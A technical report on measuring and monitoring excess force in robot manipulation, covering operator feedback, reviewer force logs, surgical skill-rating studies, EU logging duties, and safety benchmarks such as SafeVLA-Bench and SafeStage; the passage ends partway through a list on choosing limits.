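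To separate the effects of health bars and filtering, the team would have needed to test at least two more sets of policies on the physical arm, one trained on unfiltered demonstrations with health bars and the other on filtered demonstrations without them. If the second set had also been unsafe in about 15% of trials, filtering alone could have explained the improvement, and operators might not have needed the bars. In simulation, live feedback made the policies safer without any filtering, but that doesn't show how well it would work alone on a physical robot. The team never tested filtering alone, even in simulation, since the data it filtered always included demonstrations recorded with health bars.

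The test also provides little evidence about excess force. Toppled bottles and spilled water are easy to see, and the robot could avoid both by choosing a better path. In simulation, policies trained on the filtered cereal-box demonstrations more often placed the box on the side of the shelf away from fragile objects, which a policy can learn to do without learning to grip more gently.

### Setting up feedback for demonstrations

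A developer who wants operators to handle objects gently first needs to measure the force that could cause the harm. If the concern is crushing, the feedback has to come from the gripper, not the wrist sensor. The warning should start below the object's damage threshold but above the force needed to lift it. For the simulated egg that Park and colleagues tested, those forces were about 5.1 N and 0.43 N per jaw, so a warning at 3 N would leave a margin on both sides.

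Live feedback helps operators limit a sustained squeeze more than an impact. People take roughly 200 ms to react to a vibration. A gripper that presses 25 N harder during a robot's 50 ms reaction time would press 100 N harder in the 200 ms a person needs. A hand control that pushes back can slow the operator's hand sooner, but a 10 ms impact is over before either vibration or resistance can help. To prevent hard impacts, the operator has to approach slowly or the robot has to limit its own speed.

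Two experienced surgeons who tried Klok and colleagues' grasper preferred feedback in short pulses to continuous vibration. One of them recommended offering only one or two force settings, because surgeons are not used to estimating force in newtons. Operators should practise with the feedback before recording demonstrations, so that they do not drop objects when a control suddenly resists.

The developer should store the force readings even when operators can feel the forces, because some demonstrations will still exceed the limit and the readings make these easy to remove. It is also worth recording some demonstrations without feedback and comparing the forces, to see whether feedback makes these operators gentler with these objects before anyone trains a policy on the data. Each operator should alternate between the two conditions so that practice does not favour either one.

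## Giving reviewers force logs after the fact

An operator who feels a control vibrate at 3 N can still loosen the grip, but a reviewer who opens the force log the next day can only decide what to do about the rollout, such as excluding it from the training data or sending the object for inspection. Many reviewers have also never read a force trace and would not know whether a 12 N spike matters. How much a log adds depends first on how well reviewers judge force from video alone.

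Most of the evidence comes from surgery, where experts have long scored recordings of operations. The usual scale for robotic surgery is the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS). Raters give one to five points for each of five skills: depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, control of the robot and "force sensitivity". Totals range from 5 to 25.

### Video scores and measured force

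In *Robotic hepaticojejunostomy training in novices using robotic simulation and dry-lab suturing (ROSIM)*, Menso, Rahimi and colleagues (2024) recorded both video and force. Twenty surgeons in training, all new to robotic stitching, joined an artificial bile duct to an artificial bowel, once after each of two training sessions. Two raters scored the videos without knowing whose they were, on a scale similar to GEARS that includes gentleness. A sensor measured the force on the tissue every 20 ms. In both rounds, gentleness scores tended to be lower when measured force was higher, so the raters could tell something about force from the video.

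But the two raters agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20 in the first round and 0.16 in the second.

A good overall score did not guarantee low force either. In the second round, trainees who had started on a simulator averaged 3.3 out of 5, against 2.5 for those who had started on stitching pads. But the simulator group exceeded 4 N, the team's benchmark for possible tissue damage, more often. Lost data may explain part of this difference, because the count covered ten trainees in the simulator group and nine in the other. The highest single force, 151.9 N, came from the stitching-pad group.

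Brown, O'Brien and colleagues (2017), in *Using Contact Forces and Robot Arm Accelerations to Automatically Rate Surgeon Skill*, tried to predict GEARS scores from sensor data. They asked 38 people of varying skill to move pegs with a da Vinci robot, and three raters scored the attempts. They then trained software to predict the scores from contact force, vibration and completion time. Its predictions agreed well with the raters' scores even without the force data. The raters may still have noticed force, since rough handling also shakes the instruments. But a system can evidently match human raters without measuring force, so this agreement does not prove that the system detects excess force.

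Brown and Kuchenbecker (2023), in *Effects of Automated Skill Assessment on Robotic Surgery Training*, gave about half of 29 trainees automatic GEARS scores after each of five attempts. The trainees who saw their scores improved at a similar rate to those who did not, but rated their own improvement lower.

Video scores agree best with force measurements when operators differ widely in skill. In *Objective assessment of robotic surgical skill using instrument contact vibrations* (2016), five experienced surgeons generally used less force than eight novices and received higher scores from four raters. Groups this far apart in skill also differ in many visible ways, so the raters could have ranked them correctly without judging force.

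### Crowd scores and expert scores

Scoring by experts is slow, so some hospitals have tried using trained non-experts. In *Evaluating the evaluators*, Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025) sent 70 videos by 48 surgeons to C-SATS, a company that trains non-experts to give GEARS scores. For gallbladder removal, senior trainees averaged 20.21 points and practising surgeons 20.25. The two groups' force sensitivity scores did not differ significantly at any stage of the operation. Total scores rose with the number of operations a surgeon had done, but not among the trainees.

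The two groups may have handled tissue equally well, since the trainees were near the end of their training and nobody measured force. *Force-based assessment of tissue handling skills in simulation training for robot-assisted surgery* reports that force readings distinguished experts from both intermediates and novices in a different set of training tasks.

Untrained raters score video less reliably than experienced surgeons. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023), 149 volunteers scored videos of simulated prostate operations. The reliability between raters was 0.29, compared with 0.61 for two experienced surgeons who had practised scoring together. In 49% of the ratings of novices and 52% of the ratings of specialists, the volunteers said they would trust the surgeon to operate on them.

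Even expert scores may not predict harm. *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026) compared GEARS scores with complications after 164 operations on organs such as the stomach, liver and pancreas. At least two experts scored each video. Neither the total score nor the force sensitivity score predicted complications.

One extra point for force sensitivity was associated with 2.06 times the odds of a complication, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.29 to 14.5, is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. The scores barely varied between operations, and the complications included pneumonia and readmission, which have many causes besides rough handling. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether force matters, and it doesn't support using a video score to decide whether an operation was safe.

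Trute, Alijani and Erden (2024) suggest in *Visual cues of soft-tissue behaviour in minimal-invasive and robotic surgery* that a squeeze is especially hard to judge by eye. The instrument hides the point of contact, as a robot's gripper does, and may move the tissue less visibly in a squeeze than in a sideways pull.

### FARPLS and the features raters overlook

The closest test with robot clips is *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), which presents a labelling system that points out unusual features beside each video. The researchers first interviewed 12 people who had compared clips of a simulated arm putting a can into a bin. Some noted that contact force is invisible in such clips, and participants said they would consider it if they had the information.

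The system calculates 11 features for each clip, including speed, collisions and the highest force the gripper exerts. It then charts the feature on which the clip lies furthest from the average. Raters therefore saw force only when it was the most unusual feature of one of the two clips. Buttons replay key moments, such as a collision or the release of the can, but none replays the moment of peak force.

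Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 42 people to use either this system or plain side-by-side videos. Each person judged 105 pairs, plus ten repeats to check consistency. People who had the extra information gave the same answer on 89% of the repeated pairs, compared with 79% for those who saw only plain video. They also took 39% longer, about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12.

In interviews afterwards, 14 of the 21 people who had seen plain video said they had not noticed contact force, and 18 said they had not noticed power use, but none had missed collisions. People in the other group said they had noticed all 11 features, but the system had named the features for them. The groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were in their answers, even though most of the plain-video group had overlooked force.

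The gain in consistency may not have come from the force charts, because the system also chose the order of the pairs, replayed key moments and sent messages of encouragement. Raters can also be consistent without being accurate. For example, a rater who always picks the faster robot would score 100% for consistency. The team did not check the choices against damage or train a reward model on them.

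Highlighting whatever is unusual can also miss forces that are unsafe but typical of the policy. Suppose a policy grips eggs with an average force of 10 N and a standard deviation of 2 N. A grip of 11 N would look ordinary and probably get no chart, although the simulated eggs in Park and colleagues' benchmark began to crack at about 5 N. A reviewer needs to compare the force with the object's limit, whatever the other rollouts look like. Similarly, some participants wanted the system always to show features that nobody can see, and one wanted a measure of each collision's severity.

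No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people or models judge the same rollouts with and without a force plot, though the tools for such a test exist. *ATLAS* (2026), for example, displays a robot's sensor readings under the video, and users can drag along the timeline to inspect a moment. Its labels record which action the robot performed and whether it succeeded, but not whether it caused harm.

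### Surgeons reading their own force logs

The da Vinci 5 already gives surgeons force data alongside the video after an operation. Erstad, Fazal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 of these surgeons for *Qualitative perspectives of early surgeon users*. Some valued the data for teaching and self-improvement, but others did not know how to use the numbers to operate better. One pointed out that surgeons do not yet know how much force each tissue can safely take. The interviewees were early users from a register kept by Intuitive, the robot's maker, and some of the paper's authors worked for the company, so other surgeons may be less enthusiastic.

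Umezawa, Kaneko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Visualization of Console Behavior During Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy*, show what a log can add and how a summary can hide it. They reviewed two prostate operations by different surgeons. These are the readings for one instrument:

| | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Average force | 2.1 N | 1.9 N |
| Share of time at 6.5 N or more | 2.2% | 7.7% |

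The second operation had a lower average force but spent over three times the share of its time at high force. Playing the video in sync with the force log helped explain the difference. While separating the prostate from the rectum, the second surgeon mostly pushed the tissue apart, whereas the first also cut it. The second operation was not necessarily less safe, because that patient's prostate was more than twice as large and the 6.5 N threshold for high force is not a known limit for injury.

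The instrument may under-report forces above 6.5 N, the top of the system's range, according to *Feasibility of intraoperative force quantification during robotic paraesophageal hernia repair*. In *First Japanese Experience of Robotic-Assisted Low Anterior Resection*, force exceeded the range for 4.3% to 6.4% of the time the instruments were applying force.

### A usable review record

A reviewer needs a limit to compare the force with and enough context to tell whether that limit applies. The example below is an invented record of a robot moving an egg past a person.

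| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised trace | A cursor moves along the force trace as the video plays | Finding the movement that caused a spike |
| Peak | 7.4 N per jaw, 12.3 seconds into the clip | Comparing with the limit |
| Object's limit | 5.1 N per jaw, when the inside of the shell starts to crack | Judging the peak |
| Duration | 0.8 seconds above the limit | Telling a squeeze from a knock |
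| Contact location | Both jaws, halfway up the egg | Checking that the limit fits this grip |
| Closest approach | 1.30 m from the person, with 0.99 m required at that speed | Finding near misses |
| Data quality | No missing readings; sensor range up to 20 N | Knowing what the log could have missed |

The peak force is 145% of the limit, and that percentage is the best number to put at the top because a reviewer can understand it without knowing what a newton feels like. The trace should use the same scale, with a line at 100%. If the software stretches each trace to fill the screen, a grip at 20% of the limit can look the same as one at 200%.

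The software also has to preserve short peaks when it shrinks the trace. A one-minute clip recorded at 1,000 readings a second has 60,000 readings, so a plot 1,000 pixels wide has to fit 60 into each pixel. If the software averages them, a 10 ms impact that peaks at 100 N appears as about 11 N. Plotting the highest reading in each pixel avoids this.

*Towards a Robotic Minimally Invasive Surgery Assessment and Augmentation Platform* (Machaca, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to add buttons that light up and register the start and end of each trial in all the recordings, so that the recordings can be lined up. These visible signals serve the same purpose as tapping the table with the gripper.

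The robot's closest approach to a person should have its own entry because the way people watch a robot can change what they prefer. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), participants judged a mobile robot's routes on flat video and in virtual reality. On flat video they preferred shorter, more direct routes, which sometimes took the robot closer to the person. If the measured gap is printed beside the required one, reviewers do not have to estimate the distance.

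With the record open, the reviewer can work through four questions:

1. Is the reading real? A spike with no contact in view may come from a sensor fault, a badly matched clock or a contact hidden from the camera.
2. Does the limit fit this object and this grip?
3. Did the task need that much force? Plugging in a charger takes a firm push, but pressing on the wall beside the socket does not.
4. What should happen next? The reviewer can accept the rollout, reject it or ask someone to inspect the object.

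Answering several questions about a clip need not take much longer than answering one. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, annotators who judged several qualities of each pair spent a little over half as much time per label as those who gave a single preference.

### The workload for 1,000 rollouts

Few teams can study every record this closely, so they need software to select which ones reviewers see. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 rollouts are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 27 harmful rollouts and about 49 of the 970 harmless ones, so reviewers receive about 76 rollouts, of which 36% are harmful. Reviewing these at three minutes each takes just under four hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000.

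In general, if a share $h$ of rollouts is harmful, and the filter flags a share $s$ of the harmful ones and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{hs}{hs + (1-h)f}.$$

The result depends heavily on how common harm is. With the same filter:

| Harmful rollouts in 1,000 | Clips flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 305 | 89% |
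| 30 | 76 | 36% |
| 3 | 53 | 5% |

As a policy becomes safer, a smaller share of the flagged clips are harmful, even though the filter has not changed. Reviewers of a good policy may see 19 false alarms for every real one. A lower false-flag rate raises that share. If the filter wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless rollouts instead of 5%, reviewers of the policy with 30 harmful rollouts would receive about 51 clips, and just over half would be harmful. Tightening a filter in this way usually makes it miss more harm, and how much more depends on how the monitor sets its limits.

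The filter also misses three harmful rollouts, which are among the roughly 924 that nobody reviews. A random check of 100 of those would include at least one of the three only about 29% of the time. Reviewers would also have to inspect the objects, because the video may show nothing wrong and the log has already passed the filter.

### Trusting flags too much or too little

A reviewer who treats every unflagged rollout as safe is relying too much on the filter. An unflagged rollout is only one in which the recorded signals stayed within the limits. If the robot has only a wrist sensor, even a crushing grip will not raise a flag.

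When most flags are false, reviewers may also be tempted to dismiss true ones. If a reviewer dismisses one in five true flags, the number of harmful rollouts caught falls from 27 to about 22 out of 30. The reviewer may dismiss them because the clip looks fine, but that is when the force log is most needed.

There is some evidence that people will overrule a number shown beside a clip. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots while seeing each clip's score, which the researchers offered as a guide for close calls. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip because the robot in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect. Overruling the score was reasonable for a question of taste, but it would be a mistake if the robot had cracked an egg, because viewers can't tell from a smooth movement whether the shell is intact.

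A developer can limit both mistakes by asking reviewers to judge the video before and after they see the flag, and storing both answers. Comparing the answers shows how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the log. The developer can check whether those changes are right by including unflagged clips and rollouts with known damage. To dismiss a flag, a reviewer should have to name a fault in the evidence, such as a broken sensor or a limit meant for another object, and not just say that the video looked fine.

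### Logging duties under EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its safety requirements for control systems, in section 1.2.1 of Annex III, include two logging duties:

- **Interventions and software versions.** The machine must allow a log of data about interventions and of each version of safety software that someone uploads after the machine goes on the market or into service. The log must remain available for five years after the upload.
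- **Safety decisions.** This duty covers machines with fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. They must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems. The data must last for one year after collection.

Both logs serve only to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. Neither duty requires a general record of force. If safety software stops the arm when it presses on a person, the data behind that decision would probably fall under the second duty. The force with which a policy squeezed an egg would not, unless a safety system used that measurement. It is less clear how the second duty applies to a policy that stops learning before the robot is sold. The regulation also exempts machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, where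 much of the training takes place.

A developer who wants force logs for review has to decide what to store and for how long. The logs should last at least until someone has checked for delayed damage, which can take weeks for fruit. Keeping them longer helps to trace a worn gear or a later complaint, but it also preserves evidence that others may use. One surgeon interviewed by Erstad and colleagues worried that stored videos would give lawyers more material, because an expert witness can find a fault even in an operation that looks perfect.

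## Setting automatic monitors and their limits

A monitor is software that compares recorded or live signals with set limits and flags or stops violations. The filter that selects rollouts for reviewers is one example. Someone has to decide which signals a monitor checks, what each limit is and when it applies. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) specifies all three for 58 simulated tasks and tests 24 policies. It also rescores the same rollouts with different limits, which shows how much the results depend on the limits.

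The monitor runs after a rollout has finished and leaves the task, the policy and the simulator's own success test unchanged. The tabletop tasks come from LIBERO and the kitchen tasks from a simulator called RoboCasa-365.

### Eight rules

The last two columns give the share of rollouts that broke each rule, counting only the rollouts the rule applied to. A dash means the rule was not available in that simulator.

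| What the rule limits | Limit | Broken, tabletop | Broken, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N | – | 35.6% |
| Force between the held object and furniture | 200 N | – | 1.0% |
| Highest force at any recorded contact | 200 N | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| Movement of an object outside the task | 5 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Tilt of an object while the robot carries it | 15° | 13.4% | 46.9% |
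| Downward slip of an object in the gripper | 2 cm | 0% | – |
| Highest joint torque | 87 Nm | 0% | 0% |
| Contact between parts of the arm | None allowed | 1.9% | 3.6% |

No rollout broke the torque rule, but that is weak evidence that the joints were safe. The rule's limit of 87 Nm is correct for the first four joints of the simulated arm, but the limit for the wrist joints is 12 Nm, so a wrist joint could carry seven times its limit without breaking the rule.

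### Margins and severity

Fan and colleagues wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how measured values may change over time. One rule requires the contact force $F(t)$ to stay below 200 N at every moment of the rollout. At each moment, the margin is the distance between the force and the limit, and the rollout's margin is the smallest of these:

$$\rho = \min_t \big(200 - F(t)\big).$$

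If the force limit is 200 N and the recorded forces are 20, 150, 201 and 30 N, the margins are 180, 50, −1 and 170 N. The rollout fails because the smallest margin, −1 N, is negative. A rollout that peaks at 190 N passes with a margin of 10 N, and one that peaks at 20 N passes with a margin of 180 N. A pass/fail result alone would not show this difference.

Some rules apply only under certain conditions. For example, the tilt rule applies only while the gripper holds the object more than 5 cm above its starting height, so a bottle lying on the table does not violate it.

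A rollout counts as safe if it passes every rule that applies. The margins alone can't show which of two unsafe rollouts was worse, because one may be in newtons and the other in millimetres. The team therefore converts each violation to a severity between 0 and 1. For a limit $L$ and a value $S$ that the team considers clearly severe, a measured value $x$ above the limit scores

$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{x - L}{S - L}\right).$$

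For force, $L$ is 200 N and $S$ is 400 N, so a contact of 201 N scores 1/200 = 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5, and one of 500 N scores 1. A pass-or-fail rule at $L$ would treat the 201 N and 500 N contacts alike.

Rollouts with the same score can cause different amounts of harm. The score stops rising at 400 N, so a 500 N blow and a 2,000 N blow both score 1. It also records only the worst violation in a rollout, so twenty blows of 300 N score the same as one. Pushing a neighbouring cup 10 mm scores 1, the same as a 400 N impact.

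### Switching rules off

Some tasks can't be completed without breaking a rule. Inserting a wine bottle into a rack requires tilting it about 60°, and opening a drawer means pulling on furniture. Fan and colleagues handle this with tags that describe each task. A rule applies only if the task has all the tags the rule requires and none that exclude it. A tag exempts the wine rack task from the tilt rule. Tags also exempt the drawer task from the rules on force between the arm and furniture and on moving other objects, but the limit on peak force still applies, so a robot that pulls with 250 N fails.

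Other tags exclude rules that would be pointless, such as the tilt rule for an empty bowl. Rules that need a signal the simulator does not record are switched off, which is better than counting them as passed. Between three and seven rules apply to each task, so a "safe" label covers more hazards on some tasks than on others. Anyone using the label should keep the list of rules with it.

A tag turns a rule off for the whole rollout, so the monitor can miss violations in tasks with several stages. In one task, the robot puts a mug in a microwave and closes the door. Because the door has to move, a tag turns off the rule against moving other objects. If the robot knocks something aside while carrying the mug, the monitor does not count it. Turning the rule off only while the robot closes the door would avoid this, but the monitor would have to detect when that stage begins.

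### Results on tabletop and kitchen tasks

Fifteen of the 18 policies tested on the tabletop tasks succeeded in more than 90% of rollouts, but 18% to 28% of their rollouts broke at least one rule. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe.

The more successful kitchen policies were not safer. Among five that started from the same set of initial conditions, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe rollouts stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. The most successful, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, ranked sixth of nine for safety. Unsafe successes made up 37.7% of all its rollouts, compared with 20.0% for the least successful of the five. A developer who kept every success as training data would therefore get more unsafe examples from the more successful policy.

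In the pooled comparison, 58% of failed rollouts broke rules, against 22% of successful ones. A reviewer who checked only task completion would have rejected the failures but approved the 3,324 unsafe successes.

Counting violations and measuring their severity can lead to different conclusions. In the kitchen, $\pi_0$ had the fewest unsafe successes, at 12.3% of rollouts, partly because it seldom succeeded. But it also had the worst average severity over all rollouts, at 0.318. Since 55.9% of its rollouts were unsafe, that is an average of 0.57 per unsafe rollout, compared with 0.40 for $\pi_{0.5}$.

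### How far the results depend on the limits

Scoring the same rollouts with different limits changes the rates considerably. The table gives the average share of successes that broke a rule.

| Limits | Tabletop | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| As set | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit lowered to 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force limit raised to 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Movement limit raised to 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
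| Tilt limit raised to 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| Force, movement and tilt limits raised as above, and torque limit to 176 Nm | 2.4% | 19.0% |

A statement such as "a fifth of successes were unsafe" means little unless the limits are reported with it. The gap remains under all of these changes, but on the tabletop tasks it nearly disappears when all the limits are loose.

Fan and colleagues put more weight on the ranking of policies, which they describe as largely stable. They tried six moderate changes to the limits and compared the new rankings with the old ones using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.84. However, in a third of those comparisons the ranking could not have changed, because the new limit altered no policy's score. The average for the rest was 0.75. Halving the force limit reduced agreement on safety to 0.55, and when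 the limit was raised to 500 N, the safest policy no longer held first place alone in any of the five sets of tasks. Someone choosing between two policies with similar scores should therefore check that the choice holds at several force limits.

The team also tried ignoring force violations shorter than two control steps, or 100 ms. This removed 64% of the force violations on the tabletop tasks and 30% in the kitchen. With this filter, 10% to 22% of rollouts from the fifteen most successful tabletop policies were still unsafe, and 26% to 46% of successful kitchen rollouts still broke a rule.

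### Tasks on which every policy broke a rule

On 26 of the 58 tasks, every policy that succeeded broke a safety rule in at least some of its successes. The worst task was moving an item from a drawer to the counter, where every policy broke a rule every time it succeeded. Even the best policy broke a rule in more than half of its successes at turning a knob (89.5%), moving an item from the counter to a cabinet (76.7%) and starting a microwave (57.1%).

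One explanation is that the task requires the contact and the rule should not apply. That seems unlikely for the microwave. The only rules that apply there concern force, joint torque and contact between parts of the arm, so the policies almost certainly broke a force rule. Pressing a real start button takes far less than 200 N. The policies may all have learned to press too hard, or the simulator may exaggerate the force. Fan and colleagues do not determine which.

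A careful reference run, such as the scripted one that Park and colleagues required for each task, would help to show whether the policy caused a violation. If the reference run also breaks the rule, the developer should check the task, the limit and the simulator before attributing the violation to the policy.

### Harms that the monitor does not detect

The 200 N limit comes from the contact limits for people in ISO/TS 15066, not from what objects can bear. The rule on highest force includes the gripper's squeeze, but an egg begins to crack at about 5 N per jaw, one-fortieth of the limit, and even a walnut would break well below 200 N. The benchmark also defines a 50 N limit for pressing a fragile held object against furniture, but the main results do not use it, and it would also be too high to protect an egg.

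The limit would not reliably protect people, since it exceeds the clamping limit for most parts of the body. The simulated scenes contain no people, so the monitor cannot count near misses.

Simulated forces are imprecise. The simulator calculates contact once per time step, which smooths out short impacts, and Fan and colleagues warn that the size of a peak depends partly on the software. In one tabletop scene, the first recorded frame already had a force above 200 N, before the policy had acted. Only 17 of 22,500 rollouts began with a broken rule, but they are a reason to inspect the readings when a monitor flags a rollout.

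In a small test, a physical arm controlled by SmolVLA, a VLA trained on 200 demonstrations, made 40 attempts to put packages in a box. It succeeded 26 times, but in four of those the package slipped or fell before the intended release and still landed in the box. That is 15% of successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 34%. The arm had no calibrated force or torque sensors, so one of the researchers labelled each rollout from video, checking only for slips and for movement of other objects. The test therefore confirms that unsafe successes happen on hardware, but it can't show how many involved excess force.

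### Why force limits give little warning

In at least half of the tabletop rollouts that broke the force limit, the force never stayed above it for more than one control step (50 ms) at a time. Other violations lasted much longer.

| Violation | Median duration, tabletop | Median duration, kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Highest contact force | 0.05 s | 0.2 s |
| Movement of another object | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |
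| Tilt of a carried object | 1.2 s | 2.9 s |
| Contact between parts of the arm | 1.0 s | 0.4 s |

The margin for force also shrank very little beforehand. A simple calculation shows why. If a gripper moving at speed $v$ meets a surface of stiffness $k$, the force rises at a rate of $kv$. The time between a warning at force $F_w$ and the limit $F_L$ is

$$t = \frac{F_L - F_w}{kv}.$$

At a speed of 100 mm/s and a contact stiffness of 50 N/mm, the force rises by 5,000 N per second and goes from 100 to 200 N in 20 ms. A monitor that samples the force every 50 ms could record a harmless value at one step and a violation at the next.

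A live monitor has more time to act on tilt. If it stops the arm when a cup tilts to 15°, it may prevent a spill at 30°. Stopping the arm when another object has moved 5 mm may keep that object from falling off the table, though it will already be out of place.

To limit force, the robot needs a faster check in the arm's own controller, which can run about 1,000 times a second, and the check has to act before the force reaches the limit. If the arm takes a time $T$ to react and keeps moving at speed $v$ until then, it should begin to stop at

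$$F_{\text{stop}} = F_L - kvT.$$

For example, if a gripper's force rises by 25 N during its 50 ms reaction time, the trigger must be set at 35 N to stay within a limit of 60 N. At three times the speed, the force would rise by 75 N, so no trigger could keep it below 60 N and the robot would have to approach more slowly. The real overshoot is larger because the gripper keeps moving while it brakes.

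Contact force can rise well past the threshold that triggers a stop. In *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots by Kinetostatic Analysis* (2023), a parallel robot, which moves one platform with several linked arms, stopped when its estimate of contact force passed 12 N. The platform reached up to 0.9 m/s before hitting a flexible traffic cone. The robot detected the collision within about 10 ms, but the force still peaked at 80 N.

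Delay is not a problem when the monitor reviews the log after the rollout. If the log recorded the peak, the monitor can still exclude the rollout from the training data.

### Live collision detection and false stops

The simplest monitors on industrial arms stop the robot when the motor torque, or its rate of change, exceeds a fixed value. Haddadin and colleagues rate both methods as easy to run but insensitive. A better industrial method records the torque during a repeated movement and stops the arm if the torque on a later run differs too much from the record. This method needs no model of the arm, but the robot must follow the same path accurately each time. It does not suit a VLA, which generates its path during the task.

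The momentum observer works on any path, but a threshold high enough to prevent most false stops also makes it miss light contacts and detect soft ones late. Lowering the threshold reduces these problems but causes more false stops.

Shao, Singh and colleagues measured this trade-off at Amazon on a 3.2 kg arm with four joints and no torque sensors (*Collision Detection for Low-Cost Robot Manipulators Using Probabilistic Residual Torque Modeling*, 2025). This is a harder case than a good industrial arm because friction and modelling errors are larger. They pushed the moving arm by hand with forces of 2 to 20 N for 0.2 to 4 seconds.

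They compared fixed thresholds with a method that learns how the observer's estimate normally varies with each joint's speed. The arm first moves freely for a while. Afterwards, the software reports a contact whenever a reading would be improbable without one. With each method set to register contact for 90% of the time it was present, these were the false alarms:

| Method | Share of contact-free time with a false alarm |
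|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 17% |
| Fixed threshold after subtracting estimated friction | 14% |
| Learned from free movement | 7% |

Even a 7% false alarm rate means about four seconds of false alarm in every contact-free minute. A robot that stopped each time would get little done, and the researchers acknowledge that this rate may be too high for some uses. Every method took about 50 ms to detect contact, so the learned method reduces false stops but doesn't give the arm more time to react.

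*MAD-CNN* (2023) describes a neural network for arms with adjustable joint stiffness that missed none of 516 collisions, detected them after 12 ms on average and gave 20% fewer false alarms than the methods it was compared with. The true miss rate in similar conditions is probably below 0.6%. For a developer, the number of false stops per hour is more useful than the 20% reduction, because a robot can stop often even when each check is very reliable. At 1,000 checks a second, a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per check gives 3.6 false stops an hour.

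Waiting for several high readings in a row reduces false alarms from random noise. At 1,000 readings per second, waiting for five takes about 5 ms. At 20 readings per second, waiting for just one more takes 50 ms, and by then most of the tabletop force violations in *SafeVLA-Bench* would have ended. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) similarly warns that although frequent false alarms lower operators' trust in the robot, showing them only persistent alarms can hide a real one that occurs once. It also describes software that learns which alarms operators dismiss. This could backfire when an alarm concerns a force that nobody can see.

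Another way to reduce unnecessary stops is to ignore contacts that are too weak to matter. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) used a UR10e, a collaborative industrial arm, fitted with 11 pressure-sensitive pads. In standard industrial use, any contact with the pads stops the robot. The study's software instead estimates the force and uses the estimate to determine whether the robot stops or continues. If the estimate is too low, the robot could continue after a hard contact, so the developer has to test for that error too.

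Stopping the arm is not always safe either. Haddadin and colleagues point out that a stopped arm can block a person or hold them in place. It may be better for the arm to back away or let its joints yield, depending on where the contact is.

Some monitors flag unusual signals rather than applying a fixed limit for harm. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2025) used signals such as force and torque to detect misaligned parts and blocked targets. On cabling and screwing tasks, its method scored a randomly chosen failure as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal run over 96% of the time. Such monitors suit faults that nobody listed in advance, but they would not flag a robot that always presses too hard, because the excess force would look normal.

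### Hazards before, during and after the task

A force limit also does not check whether the robot does things in the right order. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 97 simulated tasks, each with at least one safe and one unsafe way to succeed. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can to a plate while a bottle is standing on the can. If the robot lifts the can first, the bottle falls, but the task still counts as a success because the can reaches the plate.

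Each task has one safety check, at the earliest stage where the hazard should change what the robot does:

- **Before:** the robot has to deal with an existing hazard, such as the bottle, before it moves the target.
- **During:** it has to avoid hitting protected objects, passing too close to them or carrying something heavy above them.
- **After:** the result has to be stable. The simulation holds the robot still for five seconds after success and checks whether anything slides, rolls or falls.

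Four policies attempted every task 30 times with ordinary instructions.

| Stage of the hazard | Tasks | Success rate | Share of successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 27 | 30.5% | 87% |
| During | 40 | 34.8% | 51% |
| After | 30 | 35.2% | 84% |
| All | 97 | 33.7% | 71% |

The 71% is not comparable with the rates in *SafeVLA-Bench*, because the team designed these scenes so that the most direct route to success is often unsafe. Instructions that described the specific hazard did not help. Success fell to 22.0%, and 73% of the successes were still unsafe.

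A live monitor has the most time to act on hazards that exist before the robot moves. For example, it could block the lift as soon as it detected the bottle on the can. The check in the simulator uses exact positions and contacts, but a monitor on a physical robot would have to recognise the bottle from camera images.

Luo and colleagues compared their automatic checks with people's judgments of 240 videos. The checks flagged 98.8% of the rollouts that people called unsafe, and people agreed with 95.8% of the flags. This is good evidence that the checks catch visible events such as a falling bottle, but poor evidence that they catch light or brief contact, which the team notes people may not see in a video. The checks also ignore contacts that do not last several frames, and five seconds is far too short to reveal a bruise.

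### Choosing a limit

1. Name the harm and choose a signal that measures it. If the robot lacks that signal, mark the rule "not checked".

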